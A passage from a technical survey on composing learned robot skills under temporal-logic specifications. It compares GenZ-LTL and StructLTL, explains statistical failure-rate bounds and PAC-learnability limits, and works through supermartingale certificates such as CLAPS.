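| Visit purple and green | 0.51 | 0.90 | **0.95** |
| Visit purple or red, then green | 0.49 | 0.77 | **0.95** |
| Visit purple, and also red, yellow and green in order, without returning to red before green | 0.13 | 0.47 | **0.81** |
| Visit yellow without touching red first, then green, and also purple | 0.25 | 0.58 | **0.84** |

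GenZ-LTL's time limit cannot help here because the green zones are gone by the time it expires. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that choosing subgoals greedily can miss a solution. They suggest trying different sequences if the agent can reset the environment, but most robots outside a simulator cannot do this.

Jackermeier and colleagues also removed the later steps from StructLTL's input and left the rest of the method unchanged. This version learned quickly at first but plateaued at a lower success rate than the full method. This result is better evidence that looking ahead helps than the table's comparison of GenZ-LTL with StructLTL, because those two methods differ in many other ways.

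StructLTL's results also weaken the argument about long formulas. It was trained on sequences of at most two steps, yet it outperformed the methods it was compared with on formulas up to 12 steps deep. Similarly, in the 2021 results for LTL2Action, it scored 0.98 on avoidance formulas deeper than those in training, while a policy that used only the next step scored 0.71. DeepLTL may therefore have trouble with long sequences because of how it encodes them rather than because it looks ahead.

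Considering one subgoal at a time still works well when the agent can recover from any choice. On the five other finite tasks in the same environment, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 92% to 100% of episodes and StructLTL in 93% to 99%, and GenZ-LTL took fewer steps on all five. Much of GenZ-LTL's performance came from the simplified observations. Without them, its success rate on the first task fell from 92% to 81%, and it took an average of 281 steps to finish instead of 179.

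The warehouse does not meet the requirements for simplified observations, so GenZ-LTL was run there without them. When the task was to pick up a crate and not put it down before reaching region B, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 6% of episodes and StructLTL in 95%. But GenZ-LTL did better on one warehouse task, with a success rate of 93% compared with 80% for StructLTL.

GenZ-LTL is a reasonable choice when every subgoal is known to remain possible after every other. If doors can lock or objects can break, the agent needs to look ahead. StructLTL learns to do this but still failed in 5% to 19% of episodes on the four tasks in the table, so learning to look ahead makes dead ends less likely but does not rule them out.

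### Choosing among robot behaviours at run time

The methods so far learn by trial and error, mostly in simple simulations. Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, published a system in August 2026 that learns from recorded demonstrations and does not use formulas in training at all. It has three parts:

1. A diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones, proposes several short sequences of actions.
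2. A predictor estimates, for each proposal, which propositions will be true when the label next changes.
3. The task automaton scores each proposal by how much progress the predicted label would bring.

The robot carries out the proposal with the highest score, updates the automaton and repeats the process. The predictor can forecast beyond the end of the proposed actions. For example, it can learn that an arm moving towards a switch usually turns on the light, even if the proposed actions end before the arm reaches the switch.

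This solves a problem with guidance from robustness, a number that measures how far a run is from satisfying or violating a formula. Robustness gives a useful signal at every step when the formula is about distance to a target, but when the formula is "the light is on", every run that leaves the light off gets the same score, whether the arm approached the switch or moved away from it.

The score of a proposal is the expected value of γ^k, where k is the number of transitions still needed for acceptance, and a failed state counts as zero. With γ = 0.9, "office needed" is worth 0.9 and "coffee needed" 0.81. Consider two proposals at "coffee needed":

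| Proposal | Predicted chance of c | Predicted chance of d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.80 | 0.02 | **0.864** |
| Careful | 0.50 | 0 | 0.855 |

The robot chooses the direct movement, with a 2% risk of breaking a decoration, even though the careful movement has no predicted risk and would let the robot try again. The automaton represents the avoidance clause exactly, but the score weighs the risk of violating it against progress. The system also multiplies the predicted probabilities of separate propositions as if they were independent, which Zoellner and colleagues say can be inaccurate when a transition depends on a combination of propositions.

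In a navigation test, the system learned from 10,000 demonstrations of reaching a single coloured region. It then satisfied every sequence of up to five regions, and three more complex formulas, in all 50 runs of each. DOPPLER, a method that trains its value function on formulas, had success rates of 12% to 60% on the three complex formulas.

The second test used CALVIN, a simulated table with a switch, a button, a drawer and a sliding door. After training on six hours of human play, the robot arm satisfied six composite instructions in 94.3% of runs on average. Two competing methods, LTLDoG and TeLoGraF, always planned sequences of states that reached the requested outcome, but the robot's actual movements seldom reached it.

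For safety rules that arrive only at run time, an optional step adjusts the chosen movement. It uses a learned model to predict where the movement will lead and changes the actions to increase the safety margin. The percentage of runs that completed the task and respected the rule rose in all three tests:

| Rule | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of a region while turning off a switch | 42% | 98% |
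| Keep the hand at a set angle while moving a door | 0% | 82% |
| Keep the gripper open while closing a drawer | 0% | 98% |

These constraints, too, are optimised rather than enforced, and the 82% shows how much can still go wrong.

The researchers trained a real robot arm on 130 demonstrations of picking up a cracker box and pouring from it into one or two bowls. In all five trials, the arm poured alternately into the left and right bowls for three full cycles, although no demonstration contained that sequence. Five trials are too few to judge reliability with much confidence.

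Zoellner and colleagues describe their controller as deliberately greedy and do not claim that it will satisfy every formula. It predicts only the next change of label, so, like GenZ-LTL, it can enter a dead end. They suggest predicting several changes ahead, but the demonstrations would then have to contain longer combinations of behaviours, which the system was designed not to need.

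## What sampled experience can and cannot show about satisfaction

Most of the success and violation rates so far come from test runs. An evaluator can turn such a rate into a bound on the satisfaction probability if the task has a finite horizon, meaning the first H steps of a run decide whether it satisfied the formula. Each run is then a trial that passes or fails.

### Bounding a failure rate

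Suppose a composed policy breaks no decorations in 500 runs of 50 steps each. If it violates the clause in a run with probability b, the probability of 500 clean runs is (1 − b)^500. This equals 0.05 when

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006.

After 500 runs without a violation, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most about 0.6%. A policy with a higher violation probability would pass this test less than one time in twenty. A single violation would raise the bound to about 0.95%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a violation.

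This is the one-sided form of the Clopper–Pearson interval. For the same 500 runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound of 5.5%, because it does not account for how small the observed rate is. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) lists both methods as sound, meaning that the interval contains the true probability at least as often as the stated confidence. The "plus or minus two standard errors" interval is not sound. After 500 runs without a failure, the estimated standard error is zero, which would suggest that the policy never fails.

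Some researchers have used conformal prediction to judge from sampled runs how likely a system is to satisfy its specification. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) argues that three papers from 2024 misread the method's guarantee. Conformal prediction produces a set of possible outcomes for the next run, and the guarantee concerns how often that set contains the actual outcome. A set containing both "safe" and "unsafe" always contains the actual outcome, so a predictor can meet the guarantee by returning this uninformative set often enough. The paper recommends ordinary binomial intervals, such as Clopper–Pearson, instead.

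### Runs from several training seeds

The calculation requires independent runs of one fixed policy from one start distribution. Researchers often pool runs from several policies instead, each trained with a different random seed. For example, Guo and colleagues averaged the rates they measured for GenZ-LTL over five policies, with 100 episodes each.

Each of these policies has its own violation probability. If all 500 runs finish without a violation, the 0.6% bound holds for the average of the five probabilities but not necessarily for each one. For example, one policy might violate the clause in 2.9% of its runs while the other four never do. The average would be below 0.6%, and that policy would still have a 5% chance of completing its 100 runs without a violation.

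The bound also does not cover a sixth policy from the same training method. If 20% of seeds produce an unsafe policy, the chance that five seeds produce none is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. Even if the evaluator knew that all five policies were perfectly safe, the 95% upper bound on the proportion of unsafe seeds would be 45%.

Choosing a policy by its test results causes a similar error. Suppose a researcher tests 20 policies on 300 runs each, and every policy has a 1% chance of a violation on each run. Each policy has only a 4.9% chance of completing its 300 runs without a violation, but the chance that at least one policy does so is 63%. The researcher must test the chosen policy again on new runs.

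### Testing skills separately

An engineer reusing skills in many tasks may prefer to test each skill once and multiply the success rates, as in DiRL. The confidence in the product must then account for possible error in each rate. If ten skills each have a 95% bound, the probability that at least one bound is wrong can be as high as 10 × 5% = 50%. For 95% confidence in the product, the engineer can divide the 5% among the ten skills and use a 99.5% bound for each.

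With 500 clean runs per skill, the 99.5% upper confidence bound on each skill's failure probability is about 1.05%. The whole task, which chains ten skills, then succeeds with probability at least 0.9895¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. If the engineer had instead run the complete chain 500 times without a failure, the lower bound on task success would have been 0.994, with the same number of skill executions.

This loss comes from dividing the confidence, not from the data. If the tests are independent, the probability that no skill ever fails is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₀)^500, where pᵢ is the success probability of skill i. When no failures are observed, the calculation for a single policy applies to the product and again gives 0.994. Dividing the confidence is still useful because it also works when some runs fail.

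Either way, each skill must start from its induced distribution, and the start states must be independent too. Suppose the engineer records 50 states in which the coffee skill ended and runs the office skill ten times from each. If the outcome depends mainly on the start state, these 500 runs give little more information than 50 would, and the 95% bound on the failure probability is closer to 5.8% than to 0.6%. For a new task that uses the skills in a different order, the engineer has to repeat the tests or find a bound that holds from every start state, which requires a model-based certificate.

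### Removing the horizon

Even without a fixed horizon, test runs can show that a policy is likely to satisfy a co-safe formula. Once the agent has delivered the coffee safely, nothing it does later can undo the success. The proportion of runs that succeed within 50 steps therefore estimates a lower bound on the probability that the policy satisfies the formula over unlimited time.

A finite run can show that a policy violates a safety clause that must hold forever, but it cannot show that the policy will never violate it. For example, a policy with a violation probability of 0.001 per step completes 95% of 50-step episodes without a violation, but its probability of a violation is 63% over 1,000 steps and approaches 1 as the run gets longer.

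The 500 clean runs of 50 steps contain 25,000 steps. If every step has the same risk, these runs are consistent with a risk of about 0.00012 per step, which gives a 70% chance of a violation over 10,000 steps. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a violation over a million steps is at most 1%, the evaluator would need about 300 million clean steps.

In practice, the risk depends on where the agent is. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves that a policy has a positive probability of keeping the agent safe forever, from at least one state, if and only if there is a non-empty set of safe states that the agent, once inside, never leaves with probability one. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), a survey, gives a similar theorem for continuous state spaces. It reports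 that no published method could then compute such sets for continuous systems.

Test runs may not reveal whether such a set exists. Suppose that after its delivery, one robot parks in a closed room where it cannot reach a decoration. Another waits in the corridor, where it has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping onto a decoration at each step. Over an unlimited run, the first satisfies "never a decoration" with probability one and the second with probability zero. Yet the second robot has a 61% chance of completing 500 runs of 1,000 steps each without a violation.

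A learned model has the same problem, because it may estimate the second robot's risk as zero when the true risk is only one in a million. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) points out that a bound on a model's one-step error does not, in general, extend to an infinite horizon.

### Which formulas an agent can learn from bounded experience

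An objective is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a single algorithm can learn it in every environment, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

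Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H labels of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies it. For example, a ∧ X a ("a now and at the next step") is finitary with H = 2.

A formula is finitary if it is both a co-safe formula and a safety formula. The running example is not finitary, even when its avoidance clause applies only until acceptance. An agent can walk around the corridor for any number of steps and still deliver the coffee afterwards, so there is no fixed H for which the first H steps of every run determine whether it satisfies the formula.

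Yang and colleagues' definition requires the number of samples to be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the impossibility result holds even without this requirement. No function of these quantities, however fast it grows, gives enough samples for every environment.

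### Two environments that look the same

The proof uses two environments that an agent cannot tell apart until it sees a rare event. Each environment has a lobby with two buttons. Each press has a small probability p of moving the agent permanently to either a goal g or a hazard h. Otherwise, the agent stays in the lobby.

| Button | First lobby | Second lobby |
|---|---|---|
| Left | to g with probability p | to h with probability p |
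| Right | to h with probability p | to g with probability p |

Take the formula F g, "eventually g". An agent that always presses the correct button reaches g with probability one. The proof that no algorithm can reliably learn to do this has three steps:

1. **No policy is good in both lobbies.** The agent leaves with probability p at each step, whichever button it presses. Let r be the probability that it leaves by pressing the left button. It then satisfies F g with probability r in the first lobby and 1 − r in the second. These add up to 1, so for any ε below one half, the policy can be within ε of optimal in only one lobby.
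2. **The agent may learn nothing.** With N samples, the probability that the agent never leaves the lobby is at least (1 − p)^N. In that case, its experience is the same in both lobbies. Whatever policy the algorithm then returns, it has at least a one-half chance of being wrong in one of the two lobbies.
3. **The required number of samples has no limit.** In that lobby, the algorithm fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N. To keep this at or below δ, it needs

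   N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 samples if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Both lobbies have three states and two actions whatever the value of p, so no sample size that depends only on ε, δ and these counts is always enough.

The same lobbies show that G ¬h, "always not h", is not PAC-learnable. The agent eventually leaves with probability one, and when it does, it avoids h forever if and only if it reaches g. Every policy therefore has the same probability of satisfying G ¬h as of reaching g.

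To extend the argument to every non-finitary formula, Yang and colleagues show that each one leaves the outcome open in some repeating situation. For the running example, this could be an empty corridor. A run that stays there forever fails, but however long the agent has stayed, it can still succeed by delivering the coffee. For G ¬d, a run that stays in the corridor forever succeeds, but the agent can still fail at any time. Yang and colleagues turn F g into any such formula by giving the states of the lobby suitable labels.

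Jothimurugan and colleagues use a different pair of environments to show that a tiny change in a transition probability can have a large effect. The agent can keep trying a door in the corridor or enter a side room whose only exit is a second door. One door opens with a tiny probability x at each try and the other never opens, but the agent does not know which is which. The best policy for one environment succeeds with probability one there and zero in the other, although their transition probabilities differ by at most x. Planning in an estimated model that is almost correct can therefore produce a policy that always fails.

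The theorem also holds if the agent has a simulator that can sample any action from any state. Learning skills first doesn't avoid the problem either, because steps in the same environment count as samples whether the agent takes them before or after it receives the formula.

But this is a worst-case result. It means that no amount of training can be guaranteed in advance to be enough in every environment of a given size. It does not imply that an agent will fail in a particular office, or that an evaluator cannot test the policy the agent has learned.

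### Adding a deadline

An engineer can avoid the impossibility by adding a deadline to the task, as in "deliver the coffee within 200 steps without breaking a decoration". This formula is finitary, meaning that the first H steps of a run, for some fixed H, determine whether the run satisfies it. Jothimurugan and colleagues reduce such a formula to an ordinary reward problem by giving a reward of 1 after H steps if the run has satisfied it.

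When p is one in a million, the agent has less than a 0.0002 chance of leaving the lobby within 200 steps. Every policy is therefore within 0.0002 of optimal for "reach g within 200 steps" and for "avoid h for 200 steps". The agent no longer has to find the correct button, because the transition that distinguishes the two lobbies hardly affects the objective.

Setting a deadline requires no extra assumption about the environment, but the guarantee holds only until the deadline. The time limits of pretrained skills can help an engineer choose one. If the coffee skill has a limit of 60 steps and the office skill has a limit of 80, a deadline of 140 steps allows every successful run of the composed policy. That deadline may still rule out a slower but more reliable policy.

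### Discounted and other continuous objectives

In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove more generally that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. An objective assigns a number to every infinite run. It is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is an H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other.

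The proof replaces the objective with a simplified one that depends only on the first H steps. The simplified objective assigns each possible beginning of length H the original objective's value on one particular infinite continuation, so it differs from the original by at most ε. A known algorithm for finite horizons then finds a policy within ε of optimal for the simplified objective. That policy is within 3ε of optimal for the original objective, so a small enough ε gives any accuracy the engineer wants.

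If a program can calculate the objective to any required accuracy, it can also calculate a suitable H. Yang and colleagues use this to show that such objectives remain PAC-learnable when computation time counts as well as samples.

For an LTL formula, the value is 1 if the run satisfies it and 0 otherwise, so two values less than 1 apart must be equal. Uniform continuity is therefore equivalent to being finitary, and this result does not show that any more LTL formulas are learnable in their original form.

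The result does apply to discounted reward machines. In the running example, a reward of 1 that arrives after the first H steps is worth at most γ^H. With γ = 0.99, the agent can ignore everything after 459 steps and be wrong by at most 0.01. With γ = 0.999, it has to consider about 4,600 steps for the same error bound. The result also covers objectives that use one discount factor for accepting states and another for all other states, like the scheme Bozkurt and colleagues describe.

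These guarantees apply to the discounted objective, whose best policy may take a quick, risky route instead of a slower, safer one. Some of these schemes give the right policy for the original formula if the discount factors are close enough to 1, but how close depends on the unknown transition probabilities. An engineer can use the durations of pretrained skills to help rule out values of γ that are clearly too low, but not to confirm that a value is high enough, because the safest route may be one that no skill has taken.

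### Knowing something about the environment

PAC guarantees are also possible for the original formula if the agent knows certain facts about the environment, such as a lower bound p_min on every nonzero transition probability. If p_min is 0.01 and an action has left the agent in place 688 times in a row, the agent can be 99.9% confident that the action never moves it. In the lobby, a known p_min also limits the number of samples needed to see an exit.

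Pretrained skills cannot supply this bound, because the transition that matters may never have occurred in training. An event with a one-in-a-million probability on each step has a 90% chance of not occurring in 100,000 training steps. An engineer who wrote the simulator may know p_min from its code, but p_min is rarely known for a real building. Other algorithms require the agent to know which transitions are possible, or how quickly the environment settles into its long-run behaviour.

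*Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) uses a policy's expected conditional distance, which skills can come closer to supplying. This is the average number of steps the policy takes to reach the target, with runs that never reach it counted as zero steps. The user chooses a limit ℓ, and the algorithm finds a policy nearly as good as the best one whose expected conditional distance is at most ℓ. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in ℓ and the usual quantities.

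If some optimal policy meets the limit, the result is nearly optimal overall. In the lobby, the best policy takes 1/p steps on average, so a user would have to set ℓ to a million to get a guarantee when p is one in a million. Svoboda and colleagues also prove that, in some environments, the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to the expected conditional distance.

This quantity helps because it turns the task back into one with a deadline. Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026), in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, extend the method to games between two players and show that the learners can ignore everything after

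H = 2(L + 1)/ε

steps, where L is the expected conditional distance. With L = 40 and ε = 0.05, this is 1,640 steps. For a single agent, the reason is that a policy whose average is 40 can have at most a 40/1,640 ≈ 2.4% chance of reaching the target later than that.

A composed policy made of skills with time limits of 60 and 80 steps has an expected conditional distance of at most 140. If the engineer sets ℓ = 140, the algorithm will return a policy at most ε worse than the composed policy, with the stated confidence. But the engineer cannot tell from the skills how long an optimal policy would take. If the composed policy succeeds in 90% of runs and a slower policy that takes 500 steps always succeeds, the algorithm can miss the slower policy and still meet the guarantee for ℓ = 140.

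### Convergence without a known stopping point

The remaining option is to let the agent keep learning and require only that it eventually find an optimal policy. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, May 2026) gives an algorithm that does this without knowing p_min when the task is to reach a target. It works because the agent can guess p_min and keep lowering the guess.

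In stage k, the algorithm sets its guess for p_min, its tolerance ε and its failure probability δ all to 1/2^k. It collects enough runs for a PAC guarantee under that guess, builds a model from them and calculates the best policy in the model. The argument that this eventually succeeds has three parts:

- The guess eventually falls below the true p_min. From then on, the PAC guarantee of each stage is valid.
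- A finite environment has only finitely many policies that choose one fixed action in each state, so there is a gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Once the tolerance is smaller than this gap, a nearly optimal policy must be exactly optimal.
- The failure probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on have a finite sum. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many stages fail, with probability one.

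The algorithm therefore returns only optimal policies after some finite stage. This is stronger than ordinary convergence, which allows every policy in the sequence to be slightly suboptimal. The algorithm does not favour quick, risky routes, because it maximises the probability of reaching the target without discounting. An LTL task reduces to reachability through the product MDP, so the result extends to full LTL.

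The agent does not know when it has reached that stage. Palasamudram and colleagues derive a lower bound on the gap, but the bound is extremely small. For an office product with 432 states, four actions and transition probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, it is about 10^(−4756). The tolerance would not get that small until stage 15,801.

In practice, the algorithm finds good policies much sooner. On nine standard benchmarks, the success rate of its policies settled at a median of stage 2. On one of them, though, the upper and lower bounds on the optimal value began to converge only around stage 16, so the agent had an optimal policy long before it could confirm this.

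*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) followed in October with a version that needs no model. Its algorithm, Quasar, is Q-learning without a discount factor. It fixes the values of target states at 1 and those of other terminal states at 0. For the 432-state office, Quasar stores 1,728 value estimates, while a full transition table would have 746,496 entries. On the benchmarks, a variant that updates each episode backwards from its end needed far fewer samples than the earlier algorithm.

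Quasar's convergence proof assumes that the agent cannot stay among non-terminal states forever. The lobby meets this condition, but an ordinary office does not, since the agent can walk back and forth in a corridor indefinitely. The standard remedy merges each region where the agent could stay forever into a single state, which requires knowing which transitions are possible. Pretrained skills do not provide this knowledge, although they may give the agent a better starting policy.

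An engineer can stop either algorithm at any time, fix the current policy and test it on new runs. For a co-safe task, if all 500 of 500 runs succeed, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the policy satisfies the task with probability at least 99.4%, whether or not learning has converged. If only 400 runs succeed, the engineer cannot tell from the test whether a better policy exists.

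## Certified probability bounds for composed policies

Test runs can bound how often a fixed policy fails from one distribution of start states. To run a skill after any other skill, an engineer needs a bound that holds from every state where the skill may begin. A multiplication rule then combines these bounds into a guarantee for the whole task, even when transitions are random and the skills are imperfect.

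### The composition rule

Suppose a task consists of k skills in a fixed order. Skill i has a start region Iᵢ and a target region Tᵢ. Let σᵢ(s) be the probability that the skill, started in state s, reaches Tᵢ without breaking its avoidance clause. The rule has two conditions:

- σᵢ(s) ≥ pᵢ for every state s in Iᵢ.
- Each target region lies inside the next start region, so Tᵢ ⊆ Iᵢ₊₁.

The whole task then succeeds with probability at least p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ from every state in I₁.

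The proof takes one step per skill. Let Pⱼ be the probability that the first j skills all succeed, and let μⱼ be the distribution of states in which skill j then ends. By the Markov property,

Pⱼ₊₁ = Pⱼ × (the sum over s of μⱼ(s) σⱼ₊₁(s)).

Every state in which skill j succeeds lies in Tⱼ and therefore in Iⱼ₊₁, where σⱼ₊₁ is at least pⱼ₊₁. The sum is an average of these values of σⱼ₊₁, so it is also at least pⱼ₊₁, and Pⱼ₊₁ ≥ Pⱼ × pⱼ₊₁. Applying this inequality k times from P₀ = 1 gives the product.

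DiRL's bound uses the sum itself, which is exact but changes whenever a different skill comes first. The worst-case rule uses the sum's smallest possible value instead, so ten skills need only ten bounds, however many sequences an engineer builds from them. The resulting bound is lower, such as 50% instead of 60% for the office skill in the earlier coffee example. The engineer can recover some of this loss by shrinking the regions. If a retrained coffee skill always has at least a 95% chance of finishing on the corridor side of the machine, and the office skill never fails from there, the bound for both stages is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95.

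Neary and colleagues prove the rule in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* for planners that choose the next skill as they go, possibly at random. They call a set of skills composable if each target region lies either wholly inside or wholly outside each start region. Their proof also covers agents that observe only part of the state, if each skill acts only on what it has observed since it started. A skill with memory, such as a recurrent neural network, must therefore clear it before starting.

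### Reach-avoid supermartingales

In a small gridworld with known transition probabilities, a program can compute σᵢ(s) for every state. A continuous environment has infinitely many start states, so a proof has to cover them all at once. In 2023, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, presented a method called CLAPS that does this with certificates. A certificate is a function V that assigns a number to each state, and its existence proves a bound on the policy's success probability. The kind that CLAPS uses, a reach-avoid supermartingale, has four conditions:

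- **Nonnegativity:** V(x) ≥ 0 in every state x.
- **Start:** V(x) ≤ 1 in every start state.
- **Safety:** V(x) ≥ L in every unsafe state, for some L greater than 1.
- **Expected decrease:** in every state outside the target where V(x) is below L, the expected value of V after the next step is at most V(x) − ε, for some fixed ε greater than 0.

A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. One example is a gambler's money in an unfavourable game. If the gambler starts with 1 coin and cannot go into debt, the chance of ever holding L coins is at most 1/L, because otherwise the expected holdings would exceed 1. Similarly, V starts at 1 or less and has at most a 1/L chance of ever reaching L. The agent cannot enter the unsafe region without V reaching L, so the probability of a violation is also at most 1/L.

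Under the last condition, V falls by at least ε per step on average. Because V cannot go below zero, the expected number of steps before the agent reaches the target or V reaches L is at most 1/ε. The policy therefore completes the reach-avoid task with probability at least 1 − 1/L from every start state, with no time limit or discounting.

### A certificate for a slippery corridor

The following example is small enough to check by hand. A corridor has cells 0 to 5, with the coffee machine in cell 0 and a decoration in cell 5. The agent starts in cell 2. Each step takes it one cell towards the coffee with probability 0.9 and one cell towards the decoration with probability 0.1. Let V triple with each cell:

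| Cell | 0 (coffee) | 1 | 2 (start) | 3 | 4 | 5 (decoration) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |

From cell 2, the expected next value of V is 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. In cells 1 to 4, V falls on average to 0.6 times its current value, so the decrease condition holds. Since V is 27 on the decoration, the certified success probability is at least 1 − 1/27 ≈ 96.3%.

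The true probability is 99.86%. If V grows eightfold per cell instead of threefold, it still decreases on average, L becomes 512, and the bound rises to 99.80%. The policy is the same in both cases, so a low bound may reflect a poor certificate rather than a poor policy.

### The CLAPS bound

Žikelić and colleagues improve the bound by using how fast V shrinks. Suppose that outside the target V is always at least some positive number and its expected next value is at most g times its current value, with g below 1. Suppose also that V cannot reach L in fewer than N steps. Then the success probability is at least

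1 − (1/L) × gᴺ.

This holds because dividing the value of V at step t by gᵗ still gives a supermartingale that starts at 1 or less. If V reaches L, it does so at step N or later, so the divided value is then at least L/gᴺ. By the gambler's argument, the probability of this is at most gᴺ/L. In the corridor, the agent needs at least three steps to reach the decoration, so the first certificate's bound rises from 96.3% to 1 − 0.6³/27 ≈ 99.2%.

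In a continuous environment, CLAPS calculates N from the Lipschitz constant of V, which limits how much V can change per unit of distance. If that constant is 5 and the agent moves at most 0.1 per step, V can rise by at most 0.5 per step. For L = 10, it then needs at least N = (10 − 1)/0.5 = 18 steps to get from 1 to 10. With g = 0.99, the bound is

1 − 0.1 × 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 0.917,

compared with 0.9 from the simpler formula. The paper gives 0.918 because it uses N = 20.

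The paper also calculates bounds for L = 100 and L = 1,000 with the same g and Lipschitz constant, and concludes that the advantage grows exponentially with L. But no certificate can have these values. Where V is close to 100, g = 0.99 requires V to drop by almost 1 per step in expectation, but V can change by at most 0.5. In general, if V changes by at most r per step, g cannot be below about 1 − r/L. With N calculated from the Lipschitz constant, gᴺ is then never much smaller than 0.37, so the new bound can reduce the certified failure probability by a factor of about 2.7 at most. This is still useful when an engineer has to multiply several bounds together.

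### The learner and the verifier

CLAPS represents both the policy and V as neural networks and trains them in a loop. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm first produces a policy without any guarantee. To certify a success probability of p, the method sets L = 1/(1 − p). Then it repeats two steps:

1. The learner adjusts V and the policy to reduce a loss. The loss grows when V is above 1 at a sampled start state, below L at a sampled unsafe state, or fails to decrease on average elsewhere. Another term keeps the networks' Lipschitz constants small.
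2. The verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space. If they hold, it returns the policy with its certificate. Otherwise, it gives the learner the points where a condition failed, as extra training data.

If the loop does not succeed, the method lowers L a little and relies on the improved bound to make up the difference.

The verifier can check only finitely many points, so it covers the state space with a grid and adds a safety margin. At each grid point x, it requires the expected next value of V to be below V(x) − τK, where τ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point. The constant K combines the Lipschitz constants of V, the policy and the environment's dynamics to limit how much the expected decrease in V can vary with distance. The start and safety conditions are easier to check because interval arithmetic can bound the network's output over a whole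 grid cell.

This makes the number of dimensions critical. Suppose the Lipschitz constants are 5 for V, 2 for the policy and 1 for the dynamics, which gives K = 20. If V falls by 0.1 per step on average, τ must be below 0.005. A square region with sides of length 3 then needs about 360,000 grid points. Adding two dimensions of the same size, for example to represent velocity, raises this to about two trillion.

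### The forward pass over the graph

CLAPS starts from a SPECTRL specification and the same kind of abstract graph that DiRL uses, but it processes the graph in a different order. It sorts the vertices so that every edge points forwards, and gives the start vertex a probability of 1. For each later vertex v, it does the following:

1. It considers every vertex u with an edge to v, skipping any u whose probability is already below the requirement for the whole task. Multiplying by further probabilities could only make it lower.
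2. For each remaining edge, it uses binary search to find the highest success probability that the learner and verifier can certify.
3. It multiplies this by the probability of u and keeps the best product as the probability of v.

If the final vertex meets the requirement, CLAPS returns the policies along the best path. Otherwise, it reports that it could not find a policy.

Each certificate covers every state in the vertex's region, so an edge has the same bound whichever path the agent took to that vertex. The search therefore avoids DiRL's problem of choosing the wrong path because of how the agent arrives at a vertex. It finds the path with the highest product of certified bounds, though another path may have a higher true success rate.

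### Nine rooms and a bound of 33%

In the 2023 experiments, the agent had to travel from the bottom-left room to the top-right room of a nine-room square with sides of length 3, without hitting a wall. Each step moved it by at most 0.1 in each direction, plus random noise. Žikelić and colleagues first trained a single policy for the whole journey. Under this policy, the agent occasionally hit a wall, and the verifier could not certify any success probability.

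They then made the centre of each room a vertex and allowed four hours for each edge. The verifier certified nine edges, with bounds between 57.7% and 75.1%. The best complete path had three:

| Edge | Certified success probability |
|---|---|
| Up one room | 72.3% |
| Right two rooms | 61.5% |
| Up one room | 74.5% |
| Whole path | 33.0% |

Another path used five edges, each with a bound above 68%, but the product of those bounds was only 19.5%. An obvious route through the bottom-right room failed because the verifier could not certify every edge.

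The 33.0% figure is a lower bound on the success rate, so the true rate could be close to 100%. None of the plotted runs of the composed policy hit a wall, but the paper does not report a measured success rate.

The Lipschitz constant of V explains much of the gap. The researchers observed values of at most 5. If a wall adjoins the start room, some point on it is within 0.8 of the start region, so V is at most 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5 there. L is then at most 5, and the simple bound is at most 80%, however good the policy is.

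Several other steps lower the bound. In the gambler's argument, a run counts as a failure as soon as V reaches L, even if the agent never becomes unsafe. The verifier adds a margin at every grid point and uses an upper limit on each network's Lipschitz constant, because the exact value is too hard to compute. Each edge's bound must also hold from the worst state in its start region, and the composed bound treats every skill as if it starts there.

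An evaluator could supplement the certificate with test runs. Žikelić and colleagues say that statistical methods usually do not apply to tasks without a time limit, since only an infinite run can show that the agent never arrives. Finite runs can still give a lower bound on the success probability, as with any co-safe task. That bound would hold only for the start distribution used in the tests, while the certified 33.0% bound holds from every start state.

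### What the certificate assumes

A certificate is a proof about a mathematical model of the environment. For CLAPS, the model has to meet these conditions:

- The engineer knows the function that gives the next state, its Lipschitz constant and the distribution of the noise.
- The state space is compact, meaning that it is closed and bounded.
- The next state varies continuously with the current state, the action and the noise.
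- The policy is a continuous function of the current state, without memory or random choices.
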